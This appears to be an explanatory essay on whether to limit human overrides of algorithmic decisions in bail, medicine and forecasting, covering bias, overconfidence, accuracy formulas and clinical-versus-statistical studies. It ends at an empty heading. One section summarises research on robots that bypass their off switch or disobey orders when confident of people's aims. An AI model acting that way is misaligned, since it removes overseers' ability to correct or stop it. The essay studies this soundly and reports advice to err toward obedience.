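# Cognitive bias and overconfidence as reasons to limit human overrides of algorithmic decisions

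## What an override is and what it must be compared with

Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use algorithms to predict outcomes and recommend decisions, and many of these institutions let a person decide otherwise. An override happens when a person replaces the algorithm's output in a particular case with their own choice. Supporters of overrides usually argue that the person will catch the algorithm's mistakes. Those who want to limit overrides argue that people also overrule the algorithm when it is right, because they are biased, inconsistent or too sure of themselves.

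*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic American city where bail judges receive a short report on each person arrested. The report gives two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. One defendant scored 5 and 4, which produced a recommendation of release with regular in-person check-ins. The report also listed the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children, and a court officer had added a warning about a threat to others and signs of mental illness. The scoring formula used none of this information. If the judge reads the report and orders detention, she overrides the recommendation. Her discretion is her authority to do so, whether or not she uses it. Judges in this city could override the recommendation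 for any reason, and did so in about 12% of the cases marked for release and 54% of those marked for detention.

The judge's extra facts are private information, meaning facts available to the person but not to the algorithm. Private information is the best reason to allow overrides, but it isn't automatically useful. Angelova and colleagues also use the term for facts that nobody should act on, such as whether the local football team won that week.

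Her decision may also contain two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is error that leans in a consistent direction, as when a judge overrates the danger from every homeless defendant. Noise is unwanted variation, as when the same file leads to release on Monday and detention on Thursday, or two judges in the same building decide it differently. A fixed scoring formula is free of that kind of noise because the same inputs always give the same score, but it can still be badly biased.

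It also matters which part of the output the decision-maker rejected. An article from the Minneapolis Fed on bail in Kentucky distinguishes a prediction, such as a risk score, from a recommendation, which attaches an action to the prediction. A judge can believe the score and still override the recommendation because she disagrees about whether that level of risk is worth taking.

Two more terms describe habits in how people treat the output. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Automation bias means accepting an algorithm's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably with under-reliance and over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice and accepting incorrect advice. But a doctor who accepts a wrong output with no sign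 of the error has over-relied on it by that definition, and it would be odd to call this bad luck a bias.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence, broadly, is holding one's own judgement to be more accurate than it is. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists had been using the word for three different things:

- Overestimation is overrating one's own performance. A student thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
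- Overplacement is overrating one's rank against others. She guesses that she came top when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is right. Researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and ranges of this kind contain the true figure less than half the time.

Moore and Healy show that overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions, so someone prone to one is not necessarily prone to the other. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, the pattern reverses. Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expected herself and her classmates to average five out of ten on a quiz, but it was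 so hard that they all scored two. Her vague sense of having done badly might lower her guess about her own score to three. She knows less about how the others did, so she lowers her guess for them only to four. She has then overestimated her own score while placing herself below the class.

The belief that matters for an override is how the judge thinks she compares with the algorithm, and none of the three is quite that belief. Overplacement is the closest, if the algorithm takes the place of the other students. But a judge could know her own success rate exactly and still override too often because she underrates the algorithm. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people do underrate these systems, even after seeing statistics on their accuracy. Overprecision instead leads to overrides through excessive certainty about a single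 case, such as whether a particular defendant will fail to come back to court.

The remedy for overprecision would be better calibration, the match between how sure someone is and how often they are right. Calibration is hard to measure when a question has only two answers, such as whether to release or detain someone. Moore and Healy point out that on such a question, being too sure of one's answer is the same thing as overrating one's performance, and a researcher can separate the two only by asking about a batch of questions.

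### The four possible results

When the output is simply right or wrong, and the person either accepts or overrides it, there are four possible results.

| | The model's output is right | The model's output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Right acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
| **The person overrides it** | Wrong override | Right override |

A ban on overrides is meant to turn every wrong override into a right acceptance, but it also turns every right override into a wrong acceptance. A partial limit does the same on a smaller scale, unless whoever writes it can tell right overrides from wrong ones in advance.

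Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases with two options each and gets 800 right. A person reviews them all and overrides 150, correctly in 60 cases and wrongly in 90. The person has corrected 60 of the model's 200 mistakes, and each correction can be cited as evidence for the value of human judgement, but the number of right decisions has fallen from 800 to 770. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides improve the total only when more than half of them are right. Errors often differ in harm, as a needless week in jail does from a missed court date, and then each type of error must be weighted. When there are more than two options, as in setting a price or a dose, the person can also correctly reject the model's figure but replace it with a worse one.

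Acceptance also doesn't show that a person deferred to the algorithm, since they may have reached the same view independently. Some experiments therefore record a first decision before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and counts only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ, so the person has to either keep their decision or switch. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation about cash bail. Decisions departed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 30.1% when the judge had not, so most of the agreement would have happened without the judge seeing the recommendation.

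Filling in the table from real records is harder still, because the outcome of the decision the judge didn't make is often unknown. If she releases someone marked for detention, the court finds out whether that person returns, but if she detains someone marked for release, it never learns whether that person would have returned. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are available only for some cases, and the decisions under study determine which ones. A single bad outcome also doesn't prove the algorithm wrong, since some people with a low risk of rearrest will be rearrested. Researchers can instead compare rates over many cases.

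### The benchmark

Most trials of decision aids test whether people do better with the algorithm than without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, collected 274 randomised trials from 2023 to mid-2026 that make this comparison, 149 of them in medicine. In all of them the person has the final say. This design suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, but it does not show whether the hospital's doctors should be free to overrule it.

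Suppose that the same person, working unaided, gets 700 of the 1,000 cases right. The trial compares 700 with 770 and correctly reports a clear benefit from the algorithm. It does not show that overrides led to 30 fewer correct decisions, because it leaves out the 800 cases the model gets right alone. Judging the power to override requires comparing the results of the person who holds it with those of the model alone, which are the results if everyone had followed the algorithm's output in every case.

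*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) separates the "AI-versus-Human" question of whether the unaided person or the algorithm decides better from the "AI-plus-Human" question of how recommendations change judges' decisions. Answering the first does not settle whether overrides help, because a judge who does worse than the algorithm on average might still override well if she steps in only where she knows something decisive. A stricter standard is complementarity, where person and algorithm together do better than the better of the two alone. When the algorithm is the better of the two, this means doing better than the algorithm alone.

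This benchmark does not always favour the algorithm. In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that following the recommendations alone would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, because cash bail would have been imposed on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. This second result is a reason to keep the judge's discretion, at least over that particular algorithm, and comparing the judge's decisions with and without the recommendations would not have revealed it.

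One adjustment is needed before the comparison is fair. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the score does. She has a different tolerance for risk, and that is no evidence of poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues deal with this by moving the score's cut-off until the algorithm would release the same share of defendants as the judge. They then calculate

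Δ = (misconduct rate among those the judge releases) − (misconduct rate among those the algorithm would release at the same release rate).

Δ is zero if the judge differs from the algorithm only in leniency, positive if her discretion made decisions less accurate, and negative if it made them more accurate. By this measure, 90% of the judges in the city studied did worse than the algorithm. The method depends on an unusual feature of bail, which is that the law in that city gives judges a single measurable aim. Judges passing sentence may weigh several aims, so a score that predicts one of them is a poor measure of the whole decision.

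The result of any of these comparisons may change over time. People may come to trust a tool too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn where it fails, and their unaided skill may change as well. A result from the first week of use is therefore weak evidence about overrides in the third year. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed measured whether effects changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was removed.

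### How much discretion a person can have

Discretion comes in degrees, and four arrangements cover most of the range.

- The person decides, with the algorithm's output as advice. Nothing happens until the person acts.
- The algorithm's output takes effect unless the person overrides it.
- The model decides, except in situations that a rule lists in advance.
- The model decides alone.

The person may have the same legal authority in the first two, but the default differs. Disagreeing with advice takes no more paperwork than agreeing with it, while overriding a default takes a deliberate step. Researchers speak of overrides in both, though the bail judges strictly belong to the first, since each judge issues the order personally.

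A single institution can restrict overrides by some people and not others. In the bail court that Angelova and colleagues studied, the officer who prepares the report can recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. Officers do this in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. The judge who reads the report can depart from the algorithm without a listed ground or approval.

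In-Mind describes an intermediate design in which the system decides alone when its confidence is high and refers the remaining cases to a person, so the person's effort goes where the model is weakest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses another, in which the person must choose from a short list produced by the algorithm, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the list contains the correct option. This restriction raised accuracy on certain tasks. Some arrangements may not be open to an institution because policies on "meaningful" oversight require that decision-makers be allowed to override the algorithm, as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes.

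### Overriding a case and stopping a system

All of this concerns one case at a time. A person can also act on the whole system by suspending it, retraining it or narrowing its use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places these two kinds of action in separate layers of oversight and gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist who thinks the AI has misread a scan changes that patient's report. A clinical safety officer monitors the pattern of errors across many patients. If the pattern is bad enough, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions, or a committee restricts it to certain groups of patients.

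The two powers require different abilities. The radiologist has to spot an error in one scan, perhaps in a few minutes, before the outcome is known. The safety officer can look at weeks of results and see a drop in accuracy that no individual scan would reveal. So we can infer little from people's poor overrides of individual cases about whether they can be trusted to switch off a failing system, and a hospital could restrict the first power without restricting the second. But Gaube and colleagues note that the radiologist who corrects a report can also pass the problem up to those responsible for the system, so a hospital that bans corrections should probably still let her record that she disagreed.

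The benchmark also changes with the purpose of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight meant to catch errors, or to make the person and model together better than either alone, from handover, where a person takes control because the system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. When a person overrides the model to correct an error in an individual case, the right comparison is the model alone. During a power cut there is no model output to follow, and the model's average accuracy on ordinary days doesn't show whether someone should be standing by.

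## The theory of when an override improves a decision

Take a decision with two options in which every error does the same harm. Suppose the person overrides a share r of all cases, and the model's output was right in a share a of those. She gives up r × a right decisions and gains r × (1 − a), so compared with the model alone

change in accuracy = r × (1 − 2a).

If a reviewer overrides 10% of a model's yes-or-no decisions and the model was right in 40% of those cases, accuracy rises by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 percentage points. If she overrides 30% of the decisions and the model was right in 70% of those cases, accuracy falls by 12 points. Accuracy stays the same when half of her overrides are right.

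The formula includes neither the model's overall accuracy nor the reviewer's. Even a model that is right 95% of the time is worth overriding on any group of cases where it is wrong more than half the time, but those cases are hard to identify. When a model is right 80% of the time, its right outputs outnumber its wrong ones by four to one, so a reviewer improves on it only if she is more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If she is only three times as likely, most of her overrides will be mistakes. The threshold rises to 19 times for a model that is right 95% of the time, and to 99 times for one that is right 99% of the time. A reviewer whose overrides improved on one model may therefore make decisions worse when a more accurate model replaces it, even if her judgement has not changed.

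The break-even point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If wrongly accepting an output does four times as much harm as wrongly overriding it, overriding reduces total harm as long as the model is right in fewer than 80% of the overridden cases. A doctor can therefore be justified in keeping a patient overnight on a suspicion that is probably mistaken.

### Broken-leg cases

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an example from Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on a Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, which the table doesn't take into account, so anyone who knows about the leg should override the table. In broken-leg cases a is close to zero, so nearly every override adds a right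 decision.

But broken legs are rare, so the total gain is small. Suppose a friend of the professor reviews the table's predictions for 1,000 Fridays. The professor has his leg in plaster on five of them, and by overriding the table on those days she gets five more predictions right. On another 50 Fridays she has a hunch that he will stay at home, because he looked tired or the film had bad reviews, and the table is right on 40 of them. Overriding on those days gains 10 right predictions and loses 40. She finishes with 25 fewer right predictions than the table, but she can cite the five broken-leg days as evidence that her overrides are needed.

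Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice things that a table misses, but if a clinician insisted that a patient was different, he wanted to look up how often she had been right when she said so before. In the formula, this is 1 − a, the share of her overrides that are right. An institution can try to estimate it without any opinion on how she reaches her judgements.

Recht also argues that she needs private information. Suppose that we score predictions by their average success, and that people with identical recorded data must get identical predictions. The best prediction for each group then depends only on how often each outcome occurs in it. If 70 of 100 defendants with the same record return to court, the best rule predicts that all 100 will return, and it is right 70 times. If a judge who sees only that record predicts that ten of them will not return, on average seven of the ten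 will, so she gets four fewer predictions right than the rule. However hard she thinks about the record, she can beat the rule on average only if she also knows something that distinguishes some of these defendants from the rest, as the broken leg distinguishes one Friday from the others.

Real rules fall short of this ideal. Recht points out that a rule can use too few features or too many, and that it becomes outdated as the population changes. Some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. A person can therefore outperform a rule just by knowing that it is out of date. But this is a weak argument for relying on overrides, because updating the rule corrects the error in every case, while a person corrects it only where she notices it.

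### Selective defection

In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002) advise against following a successful rule in general but departing from it when a case looks exceptional, unless the circumstances are very unusual. Their later book, *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), calls this policy selective defection and develops the argument against it. They reason that if a rule is more reliable than an expert, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so an expert who keeps replacing its answers with her own will do worse in the long run.

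When there are only two options, a rule that is more accurate than an expert overall must also be right more often in the cases where they disagree. This holds for the disagreements as a whole, but not necessarily for every subset of them. Suppose the rule gets 80 of 100 cases right, the expert gets 70 right, and they disagree in 30. The rule must then be right in 20 of the 30 and the expert in 10. If she overrides the rule every time she disagrees, the total falls to 70. But suppose six of the 30 involve a decisive fact that the rule doesn't consider, such as a broken leg, and she is right in five of those. If she overrides only in these six cases, the total rises to 84. The rule's higher overall accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether she should have discretion.

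Overrides improve decisions only if people can limit them to the cases that warrant one. Bishop and Trout believe that people mostly can't, and cite experiments in which experts who could override a rule found more exceptions to it than there really were.

Bishop and Trout blame overconfidence, which they describe as a feedback loop. An expert's faith in her own judgement makes her confident about each case, and that confidence strengthens her faith. Experience often fails to correct her. An interviewer who hires good people never finds out how well she would have done without the interviews. People may not learn much even from clear failures. In one study they describe, football gamblers talked about their losses more than their wins but put the losses down to flukes.

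Disagreement with a good model is evidence that an expert has made a mistake, and an expert who overrates her own accuracy gives that evidence too little weight. Bishop and Trout report an experiment in which people answered questions about causes of death and stated their odds of being right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply being right about 99% of the time, they were right only 73% of the time. Suppose an expert works with a model that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she is right 99% of the time when she feels this sure, she will be right in 92% of the cases where she feels this sure and the model disagrees. If she is right only 73% of the time, that figure drops to 23%. As long as the errors are independent, her overrides are more often right than wrong only if she is more accurate than the model in cases of that kind.

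Bishop and Trout make an exception for experts with a well-tested theory of their subject, particularly when the theory points to a fact that the rule leaves out. They call a rule "grounded" if we understand why it works. One such rule estimates how advanced a prostate cancer is from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue score and an MRI scan. Doctors understand why each of these except age is informative, which gives them some basis for recognising a misleading result. By contrast, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide adds up points for twelve facts about an offender, including his marital status and his problems at elementary school, and no well-confirmed theory explains why most of them help predict violence. People are especially tempted to override a rule like this because nobody can say why it works, but for the same reason they can't tell when it will stop working.

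Bishop and Trout consider whether to use a rule in a setting where nobody has tested it, such as applying the guide, which was developed mainly on violent psychiatric patients in Canada, to violent criminals in India. A person who rejects the rule must rely on her own judgement, which nobody has tested in the new setting either. They would bet on the rule because it has done better than experts in similar settings. This argument is persuasive when the new population is only somewhat different, but less so when there is a specific reason to think that the rule's inputs have changed their meaning. For example, if the local schools keep no records of bad behaviour, every offender will score zero on that input. Bishop and Trout recommend testing a rule against experts before relying on it for important problems in a new area. They also think that keeping a rule up to date will often matter more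 than working out when to override it.

Nobody in this debate defends following a rule in every case. A psychologist who had built a rule for predicting whether sex offenders would reoffend admitted to Bishop and Trout that people should correct the rule if it gave a dead man any chance of reoffending. For less obvious cases, Bishop and Trout endorse Meehl's advice to depart from a well-tested rule when the "situation is as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". That advice seems right for an expert whose record is unknown or poor. But if an expert's past overrides were right well over half the time, the accuracy formula gives no reason to hold her to such a strict standard, and an institution that did so would lose good decisions.

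### Numerical estimates

When the output is a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, the person doesn't have to accept it or throw it out. She can move it part of the way towards her own estimate. If w is the weight on her estimate, the final figure is

w × (her estimate) + (1 − w) × (the model's estimate).

A weight of 0 means she accepts the model's figure, and a weight of 1 means she replaces it entirely. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). They assumed that neither forecast is biased, so the size of each one's errors is measured by its error variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth.

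Let the model's error variance be 1 and the person's 4, which means that her typical miss is twice as large. If their errors are independent, the error variance of the combined figure is

4w² + (1 − w)².

This equals 1 when the person's estimate gets no weight, which is the result for the model alone. It falls to 0.8 when w is 0.2, returns to 1 when w is 0.4, and rises to 1.25 when w is 0.5 and to 4 when she replaces the model's estimate entirely. So someone much less accurate than the model can still improve its estimate, because independent errors partly cancel, but she does best by moving it only a fifth of the way towards her own.

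The break-even weight of 0.4 is exactly twice the best weight of 0.2, and this holds in general. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that the combined error variance is a quadratic function of the weight. Its graph is a parabola, which is symmetrical about its lowest point. If w* is the best weight, we can write

error variance at w = error variance at w* + K × (w − w*)²,

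where K is the variance of the gap between the two estimates. The model alone corresponds to w = 0, which lies a distance w* below the lowest point. The curve returns to the same height at the same distance above it, which is at 2w*. Discretion therefore helps until the person's weight exceeds twice the best one.

If the person's and the model's errors are independent, the best weight on the person's estimate in an average of the two is the model's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. Replacing the model's estimate with the person's beats using the model alone only when this weight is more than one half, which means the person is more accurate than the model. Averaging the two equally is safer, but it beats the model alone only if the person's error variance is less than three times the model's.

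These results also show that mild overconfidence reduces the benefit of a person's input, and only severe overconfidence makes it harmful. Suppose the person chooses the weight herself, knows how accurate the model is, and underestimates her own error variance. If she thinks it is 2 when it is really 4, she gives herself a weight of one third and the combined error variance is 0.89. This is worse than the 0.8 she could have achieved, but still better than the model alone. If she thinks she is as accurate as the model, she gives herself a weight of one half and the estimate is worse than the model's. Her input makes the estimate worse whenever she believes her error variance is below 1.5.

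#### Correlated errors

It is optimistic to assume that the errors of different forecasts are independent. According to *Combining Forecasts* (2020), they are almost always positively correlated, often highly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping information and similar methods. A sales manager and a model that both learned from the last five years of sales will tend to miss the same change in the market.

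*Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) gives the best weight for any correlation ρ. With variances of 1 for the algorithm and 4 for the person, the weight on the person is (1 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ), which gives the following results.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Break-even weight | Lowest error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
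| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The rule about twice the best weight still holds, but both weights shrink as the correlation rises. They reach zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the model's typical error to the person's, which here is one half. At that point any move towards her estimate makes the result worse, even though she is no less accurate than before.

Above that point the best weight on her forecast is negative, so the model's figure should be moved away from hers. If she predicts sales of 120 and the model predicts 110, both are probably too high and hers is further off, so the best guess is below 110. Most managers would probably dislike having their advice used this way. The weight can also be unreliable. Radchenko and colleagues show that when the correlation is high and the two forecasts are about equally accurate, small errors in estimating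 the correlation or the relative accuracy cause large changes in the weight. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

#### Bias and uncertain weights

Bias adds to the error from noise. If the person's estimates are on average 2 units too high, her average squared error rises from 4 to 8. With an unbiased model and independent errors, the best weight for her estimate drops from 0.2 to about 0.11, and the break-even weight from 0.4 to 0.22. A model biased in the same direction makes the problem worse, while opposite biases partly cancel. An institution that knows the size of her bias can subtract it, which it can't do with noise.

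In practice an institution has to estimate all these quantities from past cases. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty about the weights usually adds error to the combined forecast, so weights that are optimal in theory can do worse than a plain average. One employee's record may contain too few cases to show whether the best weight is 0.2 or 0.05, and using 0.2 would help if the best weight is 0.2 but do harm if it is 0.05.

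A fixed weight is also a compromise between ordinary and exceptional cases. If the sales manager has just heard that the largest customer is bankrupt, her error variance for this month might be 0.25 and the model's 9. The best weight on her estimate would then be 0.97, almost a complete override. This is another broken-leg case, so the value of letting her choose the weight depends on whether she can tell such months from the rest.

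### When the model may have the wrong goal

So far we have assumed that the model's target matches the institution's goal. Recht mainly objects that Meehl's contest takes this for granted. Once everyone agrees to score decisions by average success on a recorded outcome, a statistical rule wins almost by definition. But doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. For example, a clinic's booking model might predict missed appointments very well and still serve patients badly, because it fills the gaps by double-booking the people whom waiting harms most.

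*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot can take an action worth some amount U to the person, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

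If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, because she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both cases, even if the action is very likely to be good, because her choice provides information about U that the robot lacks. If the robot is certain of U, her choice adds no information, so any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her.

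People do make mistakes, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and point out that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. When the distribution for U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², they find that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (responsiveness of the person's choice to U) − |μ| × (chance that she reverses the robot's best guess).

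Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A toddler's choice barely depends on how well the car is driving, and there is little uncertainty about the car's goal, so the positive term is tiny. The case for allowing an override is stronger for an adult who makes careless choices when little is at stake but usually stops the car when it is about to hit something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer errors as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any distribution and any pattern of human error.

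Robots can be overconfident too. If a designer makes σ² too small, the robot will bypass people whose corrections it needs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a fallible person, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But a robot with almost no idea what people want is of little use to them.

#### Why a fallible reviewer can be worth keeping

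The game is about a robot's incentives, but an institution can use the same calculation to decide whether to keep a reviewer. The switch in the game blocks one proposed action, so using it is more like overriding a single decision than suspending a whole system.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. Acting without review yields 9 − 3 = 6 on average. A perfect reviewer would block every harmful action and raise the average to 9. A reviewer who errs at rate e blocks that share of the good actions, which loses 9e, and lets through the same share of the harmful ones, which loses a further 3e. Review therefore yields 9 − 12e, which is better than acting without review only if e is below 0.25. A reviewer who errs 30% of the time lowers the average to 5.4, so on these figures the institution should remove her.

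But the 10% chance of harm may come from the model itself. If the model's records leave out one kind of harm, the true figure could be 30%. At that rate, acting without review yields 7 − 9 = −2, and review yields 7 − 16e. The reviewer who errs 30% of the time now raises the result from −2 to 2.2, which is also better than the 0 from dropping the action.

The institution can decide whether to keep the reviewer without knowing which figure is right. If the model's estimate is correct, keeping her loses 0.6 per case, and if the true chance of harm is 30%, keeping her gains 4.2. She is therefore worth keeping if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the 30% figure is right. For a new system with a poorly understood goal, the chance probably exceeds one in eight. It may be lower for a system that has handled thousands of similar cases with someone independently checking the outcomes, which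 weakens the argument for keeping her.

This kind of insurance also depends on which errors the reviewer makes. Suppose a lenient reviewer blocks 5% of good actions and misses 80% of harmful ones, while a strict reviewer blocks 30% of good actions and misses 5% of harmful ones. When the chance of harm is 10%, each yields 6.15, slightly more than acting without review. When it is 30%, the lenient reviewer yields −0.55 and the strict one 4.45. An institution that judged them on results from ordinary conditions, where the chance of harm is 10%, would see no difference between them. Automation bias tends to produce lenient reviewers, because someone who accepts whatever the model proposes blocks few good actions and misses most of the harmful ones.

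#### When a machine should disobey

A machine can sometimes serve a person better by disregarding her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants, and can act on that inference instead of following the latest order. If she sometimes makes mistakes, her orders taken together can reveal her aims better than any single one. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot eventually gains by sometimes disobeying, though it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of her aims.

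This is a strong argument for limiting overrides, but the proof assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and in some runs it did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. The robot obeyed more than it needed to, but it still did better than one that simply obeyed.

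A feature missing from a model does harm because overrides that account for it look like mistakes. Suppose a clinic's booking model has no data on how far patients travel, and the receptionist keeps moving patients from distant villages to later appointments. Each change leaves an early slot empty, which counts as a mistake by the model's measure. If the clinic evaluates her overrides by that measure, it will conclude that she is unreliable and take away her discretion, and patients from distant villages will start missing the bus to early appointments.

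Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model lacks a feature. With a common method of inference, a robot that has the right features should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because it can usually find a set of aims that makes the order sensible. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period and counts how often its inference from a single order would have led it to act as ordered. If it would frequently have done something else, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them after the trial period when no features were missing.

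For now, they advise building robots that err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, agree that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but add that machines will sometimes refuse wrongly and that people should not accept every refusal. A clinic could be similarly cautious and look for patterns in the receptionist's overrides before counting them as errors. Careless mistakes would be scattered across all kinds of patients, whereas her overrides would be concentrated among those who live far away. That pattern could still reflect prejudice against villagers, so somebody would have to ask her why she made them.

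## Studies comparing expert judgement with formulas

Since the 1920s, researchers have collected evidence that bears on whether experts choose their overrides well enough to improve on a formula. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical rule predicted the same outcomes, such as college grades or success on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every study.

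Meehl separated the facts used in a prediction from the method of combining them. A formula can include a clinician's impression of a patient, scored as a number, and a clinician can read a page of test scores. Meehl wanted to know which method was more accurate, so a fair comparison gives the clinician and the formula the same facts. The formula must also predict cases that its designer didn't use to build it, because a formula fitted to 50 patients partly fits the quirks of those 50 and will look more accurate on them than on the next 50.

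In a study of Hodgkin's disease, done when it was usually fatal, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, while a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. The pathologists had found useful information in the slides but combined it poorly when they judged overall severity.

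Studies should require both the expert and the formula to predict every case, because an expert who can skip the hard ones will look more accurate than she is. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men on parole in Illinois by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each one had. Recht reports that 86% of the men whom the count marked as likely to succeed did so, and 51% of those it marked as likely to fail did fail. The figures were 85% and 30% for one prison psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for another. But the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and did so for many men, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

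### Early tests of overriding

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, describes the best-known of these comparisons. Meehl had collected the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from each profile how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He chose this task because clinicians believed it depended on reading the pattern of the whole profile, which a formula that only adds up scores should do badly. Goldberg found a formula that adds three of the test's scores and subtracts two others. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl report that the judges were right 62% of the time on average, the best judge was right 67% of the time, and the formula was right 70% of the time.

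Goldberg then gave experts the rule and let them override it. Dawes and colleagues report that the experts' judgements were still less accurate than the rule. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, most of their overrides must have been wrong.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen told people that a simple rule based on team standings picked the winner of a baseball most-valuable-player award 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse at picking winners than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

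In *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, Leli and Filskov (1984) tested five experienced clinicians and five interns on intelligence-test records from 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. Their rule compared each person's IQ with the IQ expected from their education and occupation. The clinicians and interns first judged all 24 records unaided, then again with the rule's answer printed on each.

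| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| Interns | 63% | 67% |
| Rule alone | 83% | |

Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 article gives the interns' second figure as 68%, but they got 16 of 24 right, which is about 67%. The rule helped the clinicians a good deal, but they would apparently have done even better if they had followed it every time.

The gap between 83% and 75% is weaker evidence against overrides than it looks, because it amounts to two records and was not statistically significant. Leli and Filskov also counted a group as right on a record only if at least four of its five members were right. Five people who were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, would score 53% by this method. Individually, two of the five clinicians matched the rule's accuracy when they had its answer in front of them, and one beat it by a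 single record.

The raters' confidence was a poor guide to when to override. Among the experienced clinicians working without the rule, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average rose to 0.27 when they had the rule.

### Counting the studies

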